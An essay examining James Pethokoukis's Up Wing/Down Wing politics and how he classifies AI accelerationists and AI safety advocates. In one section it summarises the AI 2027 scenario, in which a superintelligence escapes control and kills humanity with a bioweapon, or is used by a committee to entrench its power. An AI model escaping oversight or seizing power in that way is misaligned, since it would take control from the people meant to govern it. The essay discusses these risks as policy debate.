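# James Pethokoukis's "Up Wing" and "Down Wing" and the politics of AI

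## Where the terms come from and what Pethokoukis means by them

"Up Wing" and "Down Wing" describe two opposed attitudes to growth, technology and risk. Up Wing people expect economic growth and new technology to solve large problems and think calculated risks are worth taking to get them, while Down Wing people put caution, stability and limits first. The terms play on "left wing" and "right wing", and people who use them generally think the older division misses what matters most. James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington, has built his politics around these terms. He was a business journalist until he joined the institute in 2011. He writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!* and set out his case at length in a 2023 book, *The Conservative Futurist*.

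### FM-2030 and Steve Fuller

Pethokoukis took the terms "Up Wing" and "Down Wing" from the futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary. Esfandiary was an Iranian diplomat's son who played basketball at the 1948 Olympics, worked for the United Nations and published three novels before he became a futurist. Tiven recounts in *The Future Takes Forever* that he changed his name to FM-2030 in the 1980s, after the year he would turn 100. He died in 2000.

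FM-2030 bases his manifesto *Up-Wingers* (1973) on the argument that left and right disagree about how to arrange human life but both accept its basic conditions, above all death. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, quotes the central passage, in which FM-2030 calls the whole left-right establishment "resigned to humanity's basic predicament". The establishment tries to improve life within that predicament, while Up-Wingers accept no predicament as permanent. By this standard, conservatives, liberals and left-wing radicals are all "down", and hardly anyone in ordinary politics is "up".

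FM-2030 wanted to abolish marriage, raise children collectively, replace "my house" with "our house" and have a United Nations council plan transport and communications. He expected automation to produce so much that nobody would need to redistribute anything. William Danks, a libertarian who had loved FM-2030's previous book, complained in Reason's *Optimism One; Up-Wingers* that socialism plus the computer was still socialism. In a 1981 magazine piece, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, FM-2030 expected death to be rare, accidental and reversible by about 2010. His followers, who also called themselves Up-Wingers, wanted to overcome ageing and death and declared that they would not run for office.

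Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, revived the axis some forty years later in *The Proactionary Imperative*, written with Veronika Lipinska, and used it to forecast political change. Interviewed for the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he predicts a "90-degree revolution". He argues that the left is an uneasy alliance of technocrats and communitarians, and the right an equally uneasy one of libertarians and traditionalists. He expects communitarians and traditionalists to join in a down-winging "Green" pole that treats the Earth as the limit of human ambition, and technocrats and libertarians to form an up-winging "Black" pole, named for the black sky of space. An observer could check whether these groups do realign this way. Fuller concedes that a manifesto for elites is a long way from a winning electoral platform.

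### Growth in place of immortality

Pethokoukis (2022), in *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing*, credits FM-2030 with the term "Up Wing" but distances himself from him. His own model is Herman Kahn, a theorist of nuclear war who partly inspired the film character Dr. Strangelove and who took up forecasting in the 1970s. In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), Kahn predicted that technology and capitalism would bring material abundance and that humanity would soon master the solar system. Kahn wrote that man was entering "the most creative and expansive period of history", and Pethokoukis (2022) echoes him in *Imagine a US political party built around faster economic growth*, hoping that his grandchildren will remember the present as the start of "the most creative and expansive period of human civilization".

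Pethokoukis mostly wants ordinary economic policy from government: more money for science and infrastructure, more trade and immigration, denser housing, a tax code more favorable to investment and fewer of the regulations that date from the 1970s. These proposals respond to what he calls the Great Downshift, the slowing of American productivity growth from about 1973. James Meigs reports in the Washington Examiner's *The optimistic conservative's guide to the future* (2023) that, by Pethokoukis's estimate, if the pace of the 1950s and 1960s had continued, the economy would be almost twice as large and the median household would earn $125,000 a year instead of $70,000.

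In an interview with Lindsey (2024), *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis*, Pethokoukis says "I'm not a transhumanist," meaning that he does not share FM-2030's hope of using technology to escape human biology. By FM-2030's test, he is probably a Down-Winger, because he wants to make life much better within the human predicament. The distinction is a little unclear, since he would like science to lengthen healthy life, and The Dispatch's review, *Standing Beside History, Yelling 'Go!'*, notes that he quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil on a "post-biological future" with evident approval. But his aim is growth, and he expects longer life to be one of its benefits.

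He also uses the label freely, applying it to decades and television series. He counts the Moon landing and the Interstate highways among the achievements of Up Wing America, but also Social Security and the containment of the Soviet Union, which are hard to describe as technologies. In such lists, "Up Wing" seems to mean national ambition that turned out well. Since he leaves out the ambitions that failed, the lists are poor evidence that ambition usually succeeds.

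### The parts of the definition

Four ideas recur whenever Pethokoukis defines the pair.

Human agency is one part of the distinction. Pethokoukis writes in the 2022 essay that tomorrow can be better than today "if we choose to make it so". He applies the same idea to the past. He grants that growth became harder once the great inventions of the early twentieth century had spread everywhere, but insists that Americans chose their response and chose badly. Down Wingers, in his account, regard stagnation as a fact of life.

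An Up Wing society also accepts risk, including the "no pain, no gain" idea that change will hurt some people. In the book, Pethokoukis speaks of *calculated* risk, so he is not praising recklessness, but the word doesn't specify who calculates the risk or for whom.

Down Wingers put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk, while Up Wingers, Pethokoukis writes, put it "on the defender of stasis". Each side falls back on this rule when nobody can calculate the outcome with confidence. This is the sharpest of the four differences, because two people who agree on all the evidence can still reach opposite decisions.

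The last question is whether one person's gain is another's loss. Pethokoukis's Down Wingers see a zero-sum society in which faster growth, if it were possible at all, would enrich only an elite. His Up Wingers expect growth to leave nearly everyone with more. *Accelerating to Where?*, a review in The New Atlantis, objects that he combines the zero-sum belief with a different one, that some goods conflict and so one side's aim must sometimes defeat another's. That objection seems right, because a person can expect growth to raise every income in town and still dislike what it will do to the town.

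A person can hold some of the four ideas without the others. An engineer may be sure that a new reactor would benefit everybody and still think that its builder must first show it to be safe. Pethokoukis has no name for such a person, and he has added more traits to each definition over time. In February 2024, *Is a future-optimist Vibe Shift happening?* (Pethokoukis, 2024) listed scepticism about genetically modified crops, nuclear power and self-driving cars as Down Wing, along with cynicism about "entrepreneurial market capitalism". It listed confidence in the same capitalism as Up Wing, which is hard to reconcile with his claim to cut across left and right. In 2022 his historical example of an Up Winger on the left was the novelist Jack London, who wanted society to keep its efficient machines and control them, but London was a socialist and would not meet the 2024 definition.

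### Precaution and its rival

Pethokoukis blames the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before a risk is fully established, for much of what went wrong after 1970. He has used two quite different versions of it. The European Commission's wording, which he quotes in a newsletter passage that OSV's *Are You An Up Wing Thinker?* reproduces, says that institutions *may* take protective measures without waiting for proof of danger. His own wording, according to The Daily Economy's *Building the Future the Past Promised*, is that significant activities *should not proceed* until people fully understand the threats. The Commission's version lets a regulator act under uncertainty and is compatible with weighing costs against benefits, while his forbids almost anything new. Most of his criticism applies to his own version and much less to the Commission's.

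The rival rule, the proactionary principle, is to encourage innovation, manage its harms as they appear and count the benefits that a restriction would forgo. According to Kevin Kelly's The Technium, the transhumanist philosopher Max More drafted it in 2004, so Pethokoukis got both this idea and the name from transhumanists. The Extropy Institute's version, *The Proactionary Principle*, puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictive measures and calls for the measures to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

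Pethokoukis's favourite illustration is nuclear power, and he calls support for it a "stand-in" for Up Wing attitudes generally. In *Faster, Please! — The Podcast #11*, he discusses Fukushima with Matthew Neidell, a health economist at Columbia University. After a tsunami wrecked the Japanese plant in March 2011, the government halted all nuclear generation, which by Neidell's figures had supplied about 35 to 40 per cent of the country's energy. Imported coal and gas replaced it at a higher price. In some regions bills rose by 30 to 40 per cent, people heated their homes less, and more of them died in cold weather. Neidell and his co-authors estimate about 1,300 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied, which hold some 30 per cent of the population. The leading estimate of eventual deaths from the radiation is 130.

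Pethokoukis draws the proactionary lesson that a regulator who looked only at the danger of reactors would have closed them, while one who also considered what would replace them might well have kept most of them running. He also says that giving up nuclear energy did more harm than the accident. The evidence for this is weaker than the contrast between 1,300 and 130 suggests, because perhaps 1,000 to 1,200 people also died in the evacuation. If those deaths count as harm from the accident, the two totals are about equal, and the claim depends on Neidell's expectation that covering the whole country and later years would add several thousand deaths to the toll from giving up nuclear energy. The claim is already strong if the evacuation deaths are instead attributed to excessive caution.

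Either way, Fukushima is an argument for comparing alternatives, which a careful supporter of precaution could accept. Neidell says that a Chernobyl every five years would change the conversation. He can say so because reactors have run for decades and people have counted the deaths. The case gives much less guidance on a technology with no such record, which is where the two principles actually disagree.

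### Left, right and both parties

Pethokoukis argues that the divide between Up Wing and Down Wing has always mattered more for everyday life than the one between left and right, and that people on the left and the right fall on both sides of it. He names two journalists on today's centre-left, Ezra Klein, who worries that environmental rules from the 1970s block housing and clean energy, and Derek Thompson, who proposed an "abundance agenda" of more housing, immigration and public research. Pethokoukis welcomes such allies, but he told Lindsey that he would like them to admit some blame for how hard it has become to build. He also names the investor Marc Andreessen and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as builders who don't fit the usual spectrum. For the right, he cites Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative who described society as a partnership that includes those not yet born.

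Pethokoukis holds a mix of positions that few politicians of either party would fully endorse. According to Lindsey, he would double government research spending, welcome immigrants, build denser cities and perhaps pay a basic income, and he still calls himself a conservative. He explains in HumanProgress' *Reclaiming Our Sci-Fi Future* that he wants to conserve liberal democracy and market capitalism.

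In the book he imagines a "Progress and Prosperity Party" that draws on people who voted for George W. Bush and Mitt Romney and people who voted for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, but he does not expect to see one. He wrote in 2022 that strengthening the Up Wing parts of the two existing parties would be "a more fruitful path". He told Lindsey the same two years later, adding that agreement on housing and energy would matter more than a few points on the top tax rate. He did allow that one party might some day become thoroughly Up Wing and leave the other to backward-looking populists, which would be a realignment of the sort Fuller predicted, but he gives no date for it.

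### Hanson's objection

In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson, who mostly agrees with the book, made the most useful criticism of its central distinction on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that anyone who proposes a political axis should describe both ends "in terms that those on each side could embrace", and that Pethokoukis had not. This seems right. In the book, Down Wingers yearn for limits, live in a "never-ending present" and expect human-level AI to ruin the planet and then kill everyone, and no one would choose to be described that way. The reviewer in The Dispatch, once a junior colleague of Pethokoukis, also found few appeals to Down Wingers in the book.

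Hanson thought a better description was possible, and this is one attempt. On agency, a Down Winger might say that people do shape the future, and that choosing not to build something is one way to shape it. On risk, they might say that some losses are permanent and often fall on people who don't profit. On the burden of proof, they might say that anyone who exposes others to a danger owes them evidence that it is tolerable. On zero-sum thinking, they could point to a case that Pethokoukis himself records, the early Industrial Revolution in England, when output grew while wages in some trades collapsed and some families suffered for generations. Thomas, who places himself in the down-wing camp, would add that a technology often has effects no one can predict, so it matters more to be wise about limits than to find clever ways past them.

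The contrast survives this rewriting, but it shrinks. Gloom and the wish for stagnation drop out, since they were never essential to the position. What remains is a disagreement about who must prove what, and about how much weight to give to harms that no one can undo. Plenty of people would recognise themselves on one side or the other of that. Thomas still would not accept the scheme: he rejects the choice between technical progress and giving technology up, and notes that the people whom others call "down" seldom use the word of themselves. (His own picture of the up wing, which he ties to authoritarianism and eugenics, fails Hanson's test just as badly.)

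Hanson also doubted that "Brave vs Careful" could displace left and right. He pointed out that there are many rival axes and that this one is not new. The journalist Virginia Postrel drew much the same line in her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, between people who welcome open-ended change and people who want to hold society still or steer it. Pethokoukis knows the book well and calls it very influential. The record supports Hanson's doubt, since FM-2030, Postrel, Fuller and Pethokoukis have each proposed a version of the axis over half a century, and American parties still sort themselves by left and right. This is weaker evidence against the claim that the up-down divide matters most, because a division can shape what a country builds without deciding how its people vote. Pethokoukis does not appear to have replied to either of Hanson's points.

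## How Pethokoukis places AI accelerationists, and where he differs from them

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and under few restrictions, and Pethokoukis treats them as fellow Up Wingers. The obvious example is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the early browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In October 2023, two weeks after Pethokoukis's book came out, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,000 words praising growth, markets and technology.

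### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen considers AI especially important because he thinks intelligence drives all other progress. He calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and a "universal problem solver", and believes humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff". According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, he expects energy and intelligence to reinforce each other until goods are abundant and the human population can grow to 50 billion or more. He concludes that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls this "a form of murder".

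Pethokoukis's argument about Fukushima has the same form, but he weighs the deaths that caution caused against the deaths from radiation. Andreessen leaves out the deaths that AI might cause, because he puts existential risk on a list of "enemies", quoted by Thomas, along with tech ethics and the precautionary principle. A commentator in Fortune (2023) who shared Andreessen's wish for abundance objected that risk management and ethics are "modifiers", which help a society decide how to reach it. Pethokoukis's *calculated* risk would seem to require risk management and ethics too.

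Even so, Pethokoukis was delighted with the manifesto. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, he writes that the manifesto and his own book "go together wonderfully", since both men think that technology drives growth, that free markets are the best way to get it, and that none of this is utopian. He defends Andreessen against hostile journalists by restating the textbook economics that technical progress raises productivity, which in turn raises incomes. This defends the manifesto's economics well, but he doesn't discuss its passages on AI.

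In February 2024 Pethokoukis described Andreessen's posts on X as "pro-progress, e/acc, Up Wing", as if these three different labels meant much the same. Thomas reads the founding e/acc text as a demand to rush into human-level AI with no oversight, which many people who favour progress would reject. The writer Jasmine Sun, in her newsletter jasmi.news, treats e/acc as one part of a broad "progress coalition" that also includes abundance liberals and supply-side progressives, a description that seems more accurate. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a free-market research centre at Utah State University, calls Andreessen "the Up Wing of the up-wing party", which allows that some people are more Up Wing than others.

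### Musk and his warnings

Elon Musk is harder to place. When Time magazine made Musk its Person of the Year in 2021, Pethokoukis told its reporter that Musk holds a "politics of progress", the view that growth and technology solve human problems. Pethokoukis later called the remark a good summary of Up Wing thinking. Pethokoukis, in *Is Elon Musk left, right ... or something else?*, explains why the usual labels fail. Musk liked carbon taxes and a basic income and disliked billionaire taxes and regulation, and his companies had received a $465 million federal loan and billions in NASA and Pentagon contracts. (Pethokoukis also found his conduct on Twitter "appallingly unserious".)

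Musk had also called out-of-control AI the "single biggest existential crisis" facing humanity. Pethokoukis raises this himself and answers that technology both causes problems and can solve them. He quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who says that each technological fix creates a new problem to fix, and the stranded astronaut of *The Martian*, who gets home by solving one problem after another. This is a fair description of most technology, but it assumes that people survive each mistake, and a catastrophe on the scale Musk feared might leave nobody to work on the next problem.

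Under Pethokoukis's 2024 definition, scepticism about AI is Down Wing if it comes from fear of unforeseen effects. Musk would then be Up Wing about rockets and Down Wing about AI. But Pethokoukis kept him as an example of Up Wing thinking, which he wrote "doesn't mean ignoring" the risks of progress. So he seems to judge people by their general attitude to growth, even if they gravely fear one technology. If that is his rule, it should also apply to others who fear AI but favour growth.

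### Government and calculated risk

Pethokoukis gives government a much larger role than the manifesto does. Besides Social Security and the Moon landing, he lists the Panama Canal, the Marshall Plan and the decoding of the human genome among Up Wing achievements, and the state organised or paid for most of them. In *Let's cure cancer*, Pethokoukis (2026) argues for large public health projects modelled on Apollo, which cost over $300 billion in today's dollars and employed nearly half a million people at its peak. In a 2023 interview with The Hub, he supported government "moonshots" where time is short, as with carbon capture, and suggested awarding some research money by lottery.

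Andreessen names "statism" and "central planning" among his enemies. Public research is neither, so he and Pethokoukis may disagree less than their lists suggest. Pethokoukis is also unenthusiastic about state direction. The reviewer in The Dispatch finds him less comfortable with it than the rest of the techno-optimist right, and points out that he distrusts "industrial policy" while admiring its products, including the internet and SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket.

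On AI itself he stands closer to Andreessen. After the 2024 election he advised the incoming Trump administration not to "strangle AI", in a piece excerpted in the John Locke Foundation's *How Could a New Trump Administration Boost Economy*, and recommended the hands-off approach that Bill Clinton took to the internet. He went further in January 2025 in *AI acceleration*, which discusses a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford. They argue that faster progress usually lowers the risk of human extinction in the long run, because a society that moves quickly spends less time in each dangerous stage. They also argue that a society will spend more on safety as it grows richer, so risk first rises and then falls.

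The claim about time depends on whether the risk comes with each year spent developing AI or with each step of development. Suppose that reaching safe AI takes ten steps. If each year carries a one per cent risk, the total is about 18 per cent over twenty years and about 5 per cent over five, so speed helps a great deal. If each step carries that risk instead, the total is nearly 10 per cent at any speed, and hurrying only leaves less time to prepare. People who fear that a particular new system will escape control are worried about the second kind of risk.

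Pethokoukis reports a contrary result from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who finds that people who care about risk as much as most people do should be very cautious about pushing AI forward for economic gain alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify a gamble on extinction. Jones makes an exception if AI would let people live much longer. Pethokoukis gives this result a paragraph in parentheses and still ends by saying that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But he prefers targeted regulation to none. The measures he passes on from Aschenbrenner, most of which an e/acc purist would reject, include a partnership between government and industry with proper oversight, tighter security at AI laboratories and an international nonproliferation regime.

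### Wanting fast AI and predicting it

Pethokoukis wants AI to transform the economy quickly but doubts that it will, and this is his clearest difference from the accelerationists. In 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, published a viral essay, "Something Big Is Happening", in which he compared the moment to the first weeks of Covid, arguing that AI could soon match most human expertise and that ordinary people had no idea. In *AI anxiety*, Pethokoukis grants that AI may soon meet some weak definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across mental work generally, but he doubts that the economy will change as quickly.

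He argues that firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, as factories did for decades after electrification, and that the early spending can even lower measured productivity. Richer people also tend to take more leisure, so welfare can rise a good deal while output rises modestly. Finally, as AI makes some services cheap, spending shifts to those that still need human time, such as health care and teaching, and their slow productivity growth has a larger effect on overall productivity growth. He takes this last point from Jones, who compares the economy to a system of pipes in which the narrowest pipe limits the flow.

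Simple arithmetic shows how strong the pipe argument is. If AI did a fifth of the work in the economy instantly and at no cost, and everyone it freed moved to the remaining work, output would rise by a quarter. That would be a very large gain, but it would happen only once, and retraining and moving those people would take years.

Pethokoukis held this view before he answered Shumer. In *The Age of AI* (2025), he notes that electrification and computers showed up late in the productivity statistics, and in *Productivity paradox* (2025), he calls the economic impact of chatbots negligible so far. At the end of September 2026, he still writes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026) that "patience continues to be required". Jones holds a similar position. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026), he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing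 very rapidly but expects only a modest addition to economic growth in the medium term.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Pethokoukis had offered as a "reality check" the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI still needed one or two major breakthroughs. But by October, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) puts the share of American firms that use AI at a quarter, and Pethokoukis had put it at just under a fifth earlier in the year.

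So his economic argument is holding up better than his technical one. But slow adoption only limits economic output, not what a model can do as soon as a company finishes training it, including anything dangerous. The argument also weakens if AI learns to do the work that is now the bottleneck. And it counts against Andreessen's charge of murder, because if hospitals and drug regulators will need years to absorb the AI that already exists, a short delay in building the next model causes fewer deaths than he implies.

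### Whether this is conservatism

N. S. Lyons attacked Andreessen's manifesto from the right a few months after it appeared, in an essay for The Upheaval called *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*. Lyons defines people as right-wing if they value hierarchy above equality, and as conservative if they think the past holds things worth keeping. He places Andreessen on the right for praising merit and greatness, but doesn't consider him a conservative, because Andreessen expects the future to be better in every way, which leaves nothing to conserve. Lyons thinks lines from Woodrow Wilson's speeches could be added to the manifesto without anyone noticing. He calls people with this outlook right-wing progressives and counts Musk as the most famous. In his account, they judge a government by how much progress it delivers, and would accept free markets, an enlightened autocrat or a king if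 the result was progress.

Lyons names Andreessen and Musk but not Pethokoukis. The part about kings does not fit Pethokoukis, because liberal democracy is one of the two things he most wants to conserve. The part about the past fits him better, though he can draw on Edmund Burke to answer it. He told The Hub that conservatives have obligations to the past and to the future, and that they honour earlier achievements by building on them. That is a respectable conservative position and an adequate answer to the charge that he has nothing to conserve.

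This fits poorly with *FP! Week In Review #45*, in which Pethokoukis dismisses "change-abhorrent conservatism" and repeats a passage from his book that praises Ronald Reagan for loving Thomas Paine's line about beginning "the world over again". Paine was Burke's great opponent over the French Revolution, and Burke objected to exactly that ambition. The reviewer in The New Atlantis, who criticises Pethokoukis by name, takes issue with the same line. He argues that medieval cathedral builders took on projects they would never see finished because they had inherited them, and asks why anyone would do so if the next generation meant to start from scratch.

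Compact's *On AI, Bernie Is the Last Conservative* also quotes Burke, but to argue for a pause on AI, using his warning against "perilous adventures". A duty to people not yet born is a reason to care how AI will affect them, but it does not settle whether to develop it quickly.

Lyons also predicted that conservatives and right-wing progressives would fall out once they had beaten the left. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett (2026) argues that this has largely happened, and that Big Tech is in control of Donald Trump's coalition while social conservatives have been duped.

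### Billionaires and authoritarian power

Thomas objects to almost the reverse. He thinks up-wing thought serves the powerful through scale, exit and hierarchy. *Scale* means imagining a future so vast that present injustices look trivial. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^29 potential lives go to waste every second that humanity fails to colonise the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. *Exit* covers the rockets, bunkers and private jurisdictions that let the rich keep what they gain from technology and leave the damage to others. *Hierarchy* follows from treating intelligence as the highest virtue, because people then rank one another by it and democracy starts to look like rule by the stupid.

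He connects all this to the investor Peter Thiel, to Curtis Yarvin, who would replace democracies with states run like companies, and to Musk's period in the Trump administration. He links Andreessen to it through the manifesto's list of "patron saints", which includes Filippo Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who turned to fascism. Thomas opposes them and defends a down wing that starts from the idea that people depend on each other and on the rest of nature. He admits that it has little influence today and that it describes the world better than it guides action.

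Some of this is guilt by association, and part of his evidence that the manifesto belongs to an anti-democratic network is an anonymous memorandum. His better point is that people who expect technology to settle political disputes have little to say when someone uses it to take power.

Thomas, like Lyons, never mentions Pethokoukis in his argument, and most of the charges don't apply to him. Pethokoukis thinks more about his grandchildren than about distant galaxies. He wants denser cities and more public science, goals that don't fit with planning an exit, and he told The Hub that Trump's "drawbridge-up" conservatism appeals to the worst in people. Thomas's charge that up-wingers reduce life to the processing of information does apply, because The Dispatch quotes Pethokoukis describing the American economy as a "living supercomputer" whose one primary purpose is to process information.

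The point about power applies to his definition more than to his politics. His definition of "Up Wing" covers growth, technology, risk and, in the 2024 version, capitalism, but not who should hold power or how the public might remove them. A believer in Yarvin's corporate monarchy could meet every part of it. Pethokoukis's own liberalism is a separate commitment, and when he calls Musk or Andreessen Up Wing, he doesn't indicate whether they share it.

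## How he places AI safety advocates, and the objection that many of them favour progress

In *The Conservative Futurist*, Pethokoukis writes that Down Wingers expect human-level AI to cause unemployment and unrest, and then to kill us. These two fears are often held by different people. Those who expect extinction usually think AI will become extremely capable, while many who worry about jobs think the technology is overrated. Even if every Down Winger feared AI, some people who fear it might not be Down Wingers, and Pethokoukis makes an exception for Musk. The obvious group to consider next is AI safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want research, rules or delay to prevent it.

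### His writing in 2026

In July 2026 Pethokoukis challenged AI 2040, the sequel to AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. AI 2027 has two endings. In one, a race between the United States and China produces a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost all mental tasks, which escapes control and kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a committee of company and government figures controls the superintelligence and life becomes wonderful, though the committee could use it to stay in power.

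In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) dismisses the sequel by adapting a courtroom rule that lets a jury disregard everything a witness says if the witness lies about one material fact. He argues that readers may likewise treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise is "plainly absurd". His complaint is mainly economic, and he thinks it holds even if one accepts the technical forecast.

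The rule makes sense in court because a lie is evidence of the witness's dishonesty. A wrong premise in a forecast undermines only the conclusions that depend on it. If Kokotajlo's team has overestimated economic growth by a wide margin, its forecast of work and wages in 2040 is unreliable, but an AI that can design a bioweapon is dangerous even when growth is slow. Kokotajlo himself revises the scenario piece by piece. On a Lawfare podcast in August, he explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt its "Plan A". Still, Pethokoukis is criticising an argument here, and an Up Winger or a Down Winger could make the same criticism.

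In his August post, *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, Pethokoukis (2026) excuses ordinary Americans who oppose a new data centre, since they mostly dislike the power, land and water it uses. He calls the "professional activist class" behind the opposition "Down Wing through and through". In his account, these activists oppose data centres to attack AI, and oppose AI to attack human freedom and material progress. He says the groups that once presented climate change as a threat of extinction now say the same of AI. He adds that this may be "the final fight between Up Wing and Down Wing thinking" if AI proves as powerful as its keenest believers expect.

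This is a claim about motives, so it needs evidence about particular people, and one of Pethokoukis's podcast guests does not fit it well. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, told him in January 2025 that AI was the largest danger humanity faces. Ord also said that climate scientists could now rule out the two worst emissions pathways and the highest estimates of warming. He had become less worried about climate catastrophe while staying very worried about AI, which is hard to explain if both worries come from a dislike of progress.

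In October Pethokoukis (2026) traced the fear of AI to science fiction in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*. He notes that 63 per cent of Americans said in a Politico poll that AI could one day destroy humanity. He says that people in the AI world often invoke Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which humanity revolts against thinking machines and outlaws them. His examples include a magazine essay, a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence and a 20-year-old who had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, after the revolt in the novels, and was accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. We can infer very little about the essay or the bill from the alleged attack.

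He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, where a mathematician foresees a series of crises. Each looks fatal, but deeper forces are already carrying civilisation towards recovery, and the greater danger is that frightened people will make a rash mistake. The comparison helps him less than he thinks, because Asimov's characters can stay calm knowing that someone has calculated a good outcome, and nobody has done that for AI. It also fits poorly with his own definition of Up Wing, which emphasises human choice. The next day he published *Whether Space or AI, the Perils of Playing It Safe* (2026), whose title presents caution about AI and caution about space travel as the same kind of mistake.

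### The people he interviews and the policies he backs

His choice of guests suggests a more open mind. In May 2025 he interviewed the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks about a plan for managing superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance between the great powers and that widely available AI hackers and virologists would help rogue actors cause a catastrophe. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to gain unilateral dominance through AI. They also want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and to stay competitive, so their plan does not require anyone to give up AI.

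In *Up Wing/Down Wing #44*, Pethokoukis (2025) introduces Hendrycks simply as an "AI expert". The newsletter is a weekly selection of "pro-progress and anti-progress" news, but he lists the interview with Hendrycks separately at the top, without putting it on either side.

Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, a digest of 402 issues of the newsletter, describes several more such guests. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Pethokoukis that the choice between doomers and boomers is a false one, and asked for more transparency and outside audits of AI companies. James Miller, an economist at Smith College who favours free markets, puts the chance of doom above 90 per cent. He treats AI risk as a huge externality, a harm to people outside the transaction, which markets on their own make worse. Pethokoukis called him a "(rare) free-market AI doomer" in a headline.

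Pethokoukis's policy preferences are fairly clear from the same digest. He wants American officials to talk to China now about what happens after human-level AI arrives, and would fund some safety research. When the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025, he faulted it for having nothing on how to govern superintelligence, and pointed to the work of Hendrycks and his co-authors as a guide. He generally prefers rules on how people use AI to rules on the models themselves, and rejects a pause.

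He also rejects licensing. In spring 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Vice President Vance, and the White House began to consider approving the most advanced models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, Pethokoukis (2026) responds to the idea with "Yikes" and proposes instead that laboratories publish their safety practices and let independent experts verify them.

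That is close to what Brundage asked for. The remaining disagreement with many safety advocates is about the burden of proof, specifically whether a laboratory must satisfy a regulator before it releases a model or need only let others check its work. This disagreement over procedure is real, but much smaller than a final fight over human freedom.

Pethokoukis uses "Down Wing" mainly to sort people by what he takes to be their attitude to growth. He judges policies one at a time, and it would be hard to guess from his labels which policies he supports.

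### Whether going faster is safer

Pethokoukis's best answer to safety advocates accepts their concern for human survival and argues that speed serves it. In January 2025 he based this on Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, who start with the hazard rate $\delta$, the chance per unit of time that humanity destroys itself. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk $X$, which determines the chance of survival $S$:

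$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta_t \, dt, \qquad S = e^{-X}$$

Humanity can survive only if $X$ is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. In that case humanity is in a "time of perils" that it can get through. If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, with or without a burst of growth. The economists credit the famous version of the "time of perils" idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Pethokoukis quotes at the start of his piece on playing it safe.

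Suppose first that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Doubling the speed of progress then halves the cumulative risk. With an invented hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, for example, the chance of surviving a dangerous century is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61 per cent. Making the same progress in 50 years raises it to $0.995^{50}$, or about 78 per cent. A worked example in the paper gives a smaller gain because it speeds up progress much less. On a path with a 65 per cent chance of survival, skipping ten years adds about 0.7 percentage points.

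The argument about wealth relies on a model in which a planner decides, at every moment, how much consumption to give up for safety. As people grow richer, they give up more, because a little extra consumption means less to them and staying alive is worth more. As a result, the hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Even expecting growth helps, because it gives people a better future to protect. Pethokoukis made the converse point in September 2025, arguing that loud predictions of doom discourage prevention because people who doubt they will survive have less reason to invest in it.

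Spending less time in danger doesn't help if the danger comes with each new technology rather than each year, as in the earlier example of ten risky steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) give the example of "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact".

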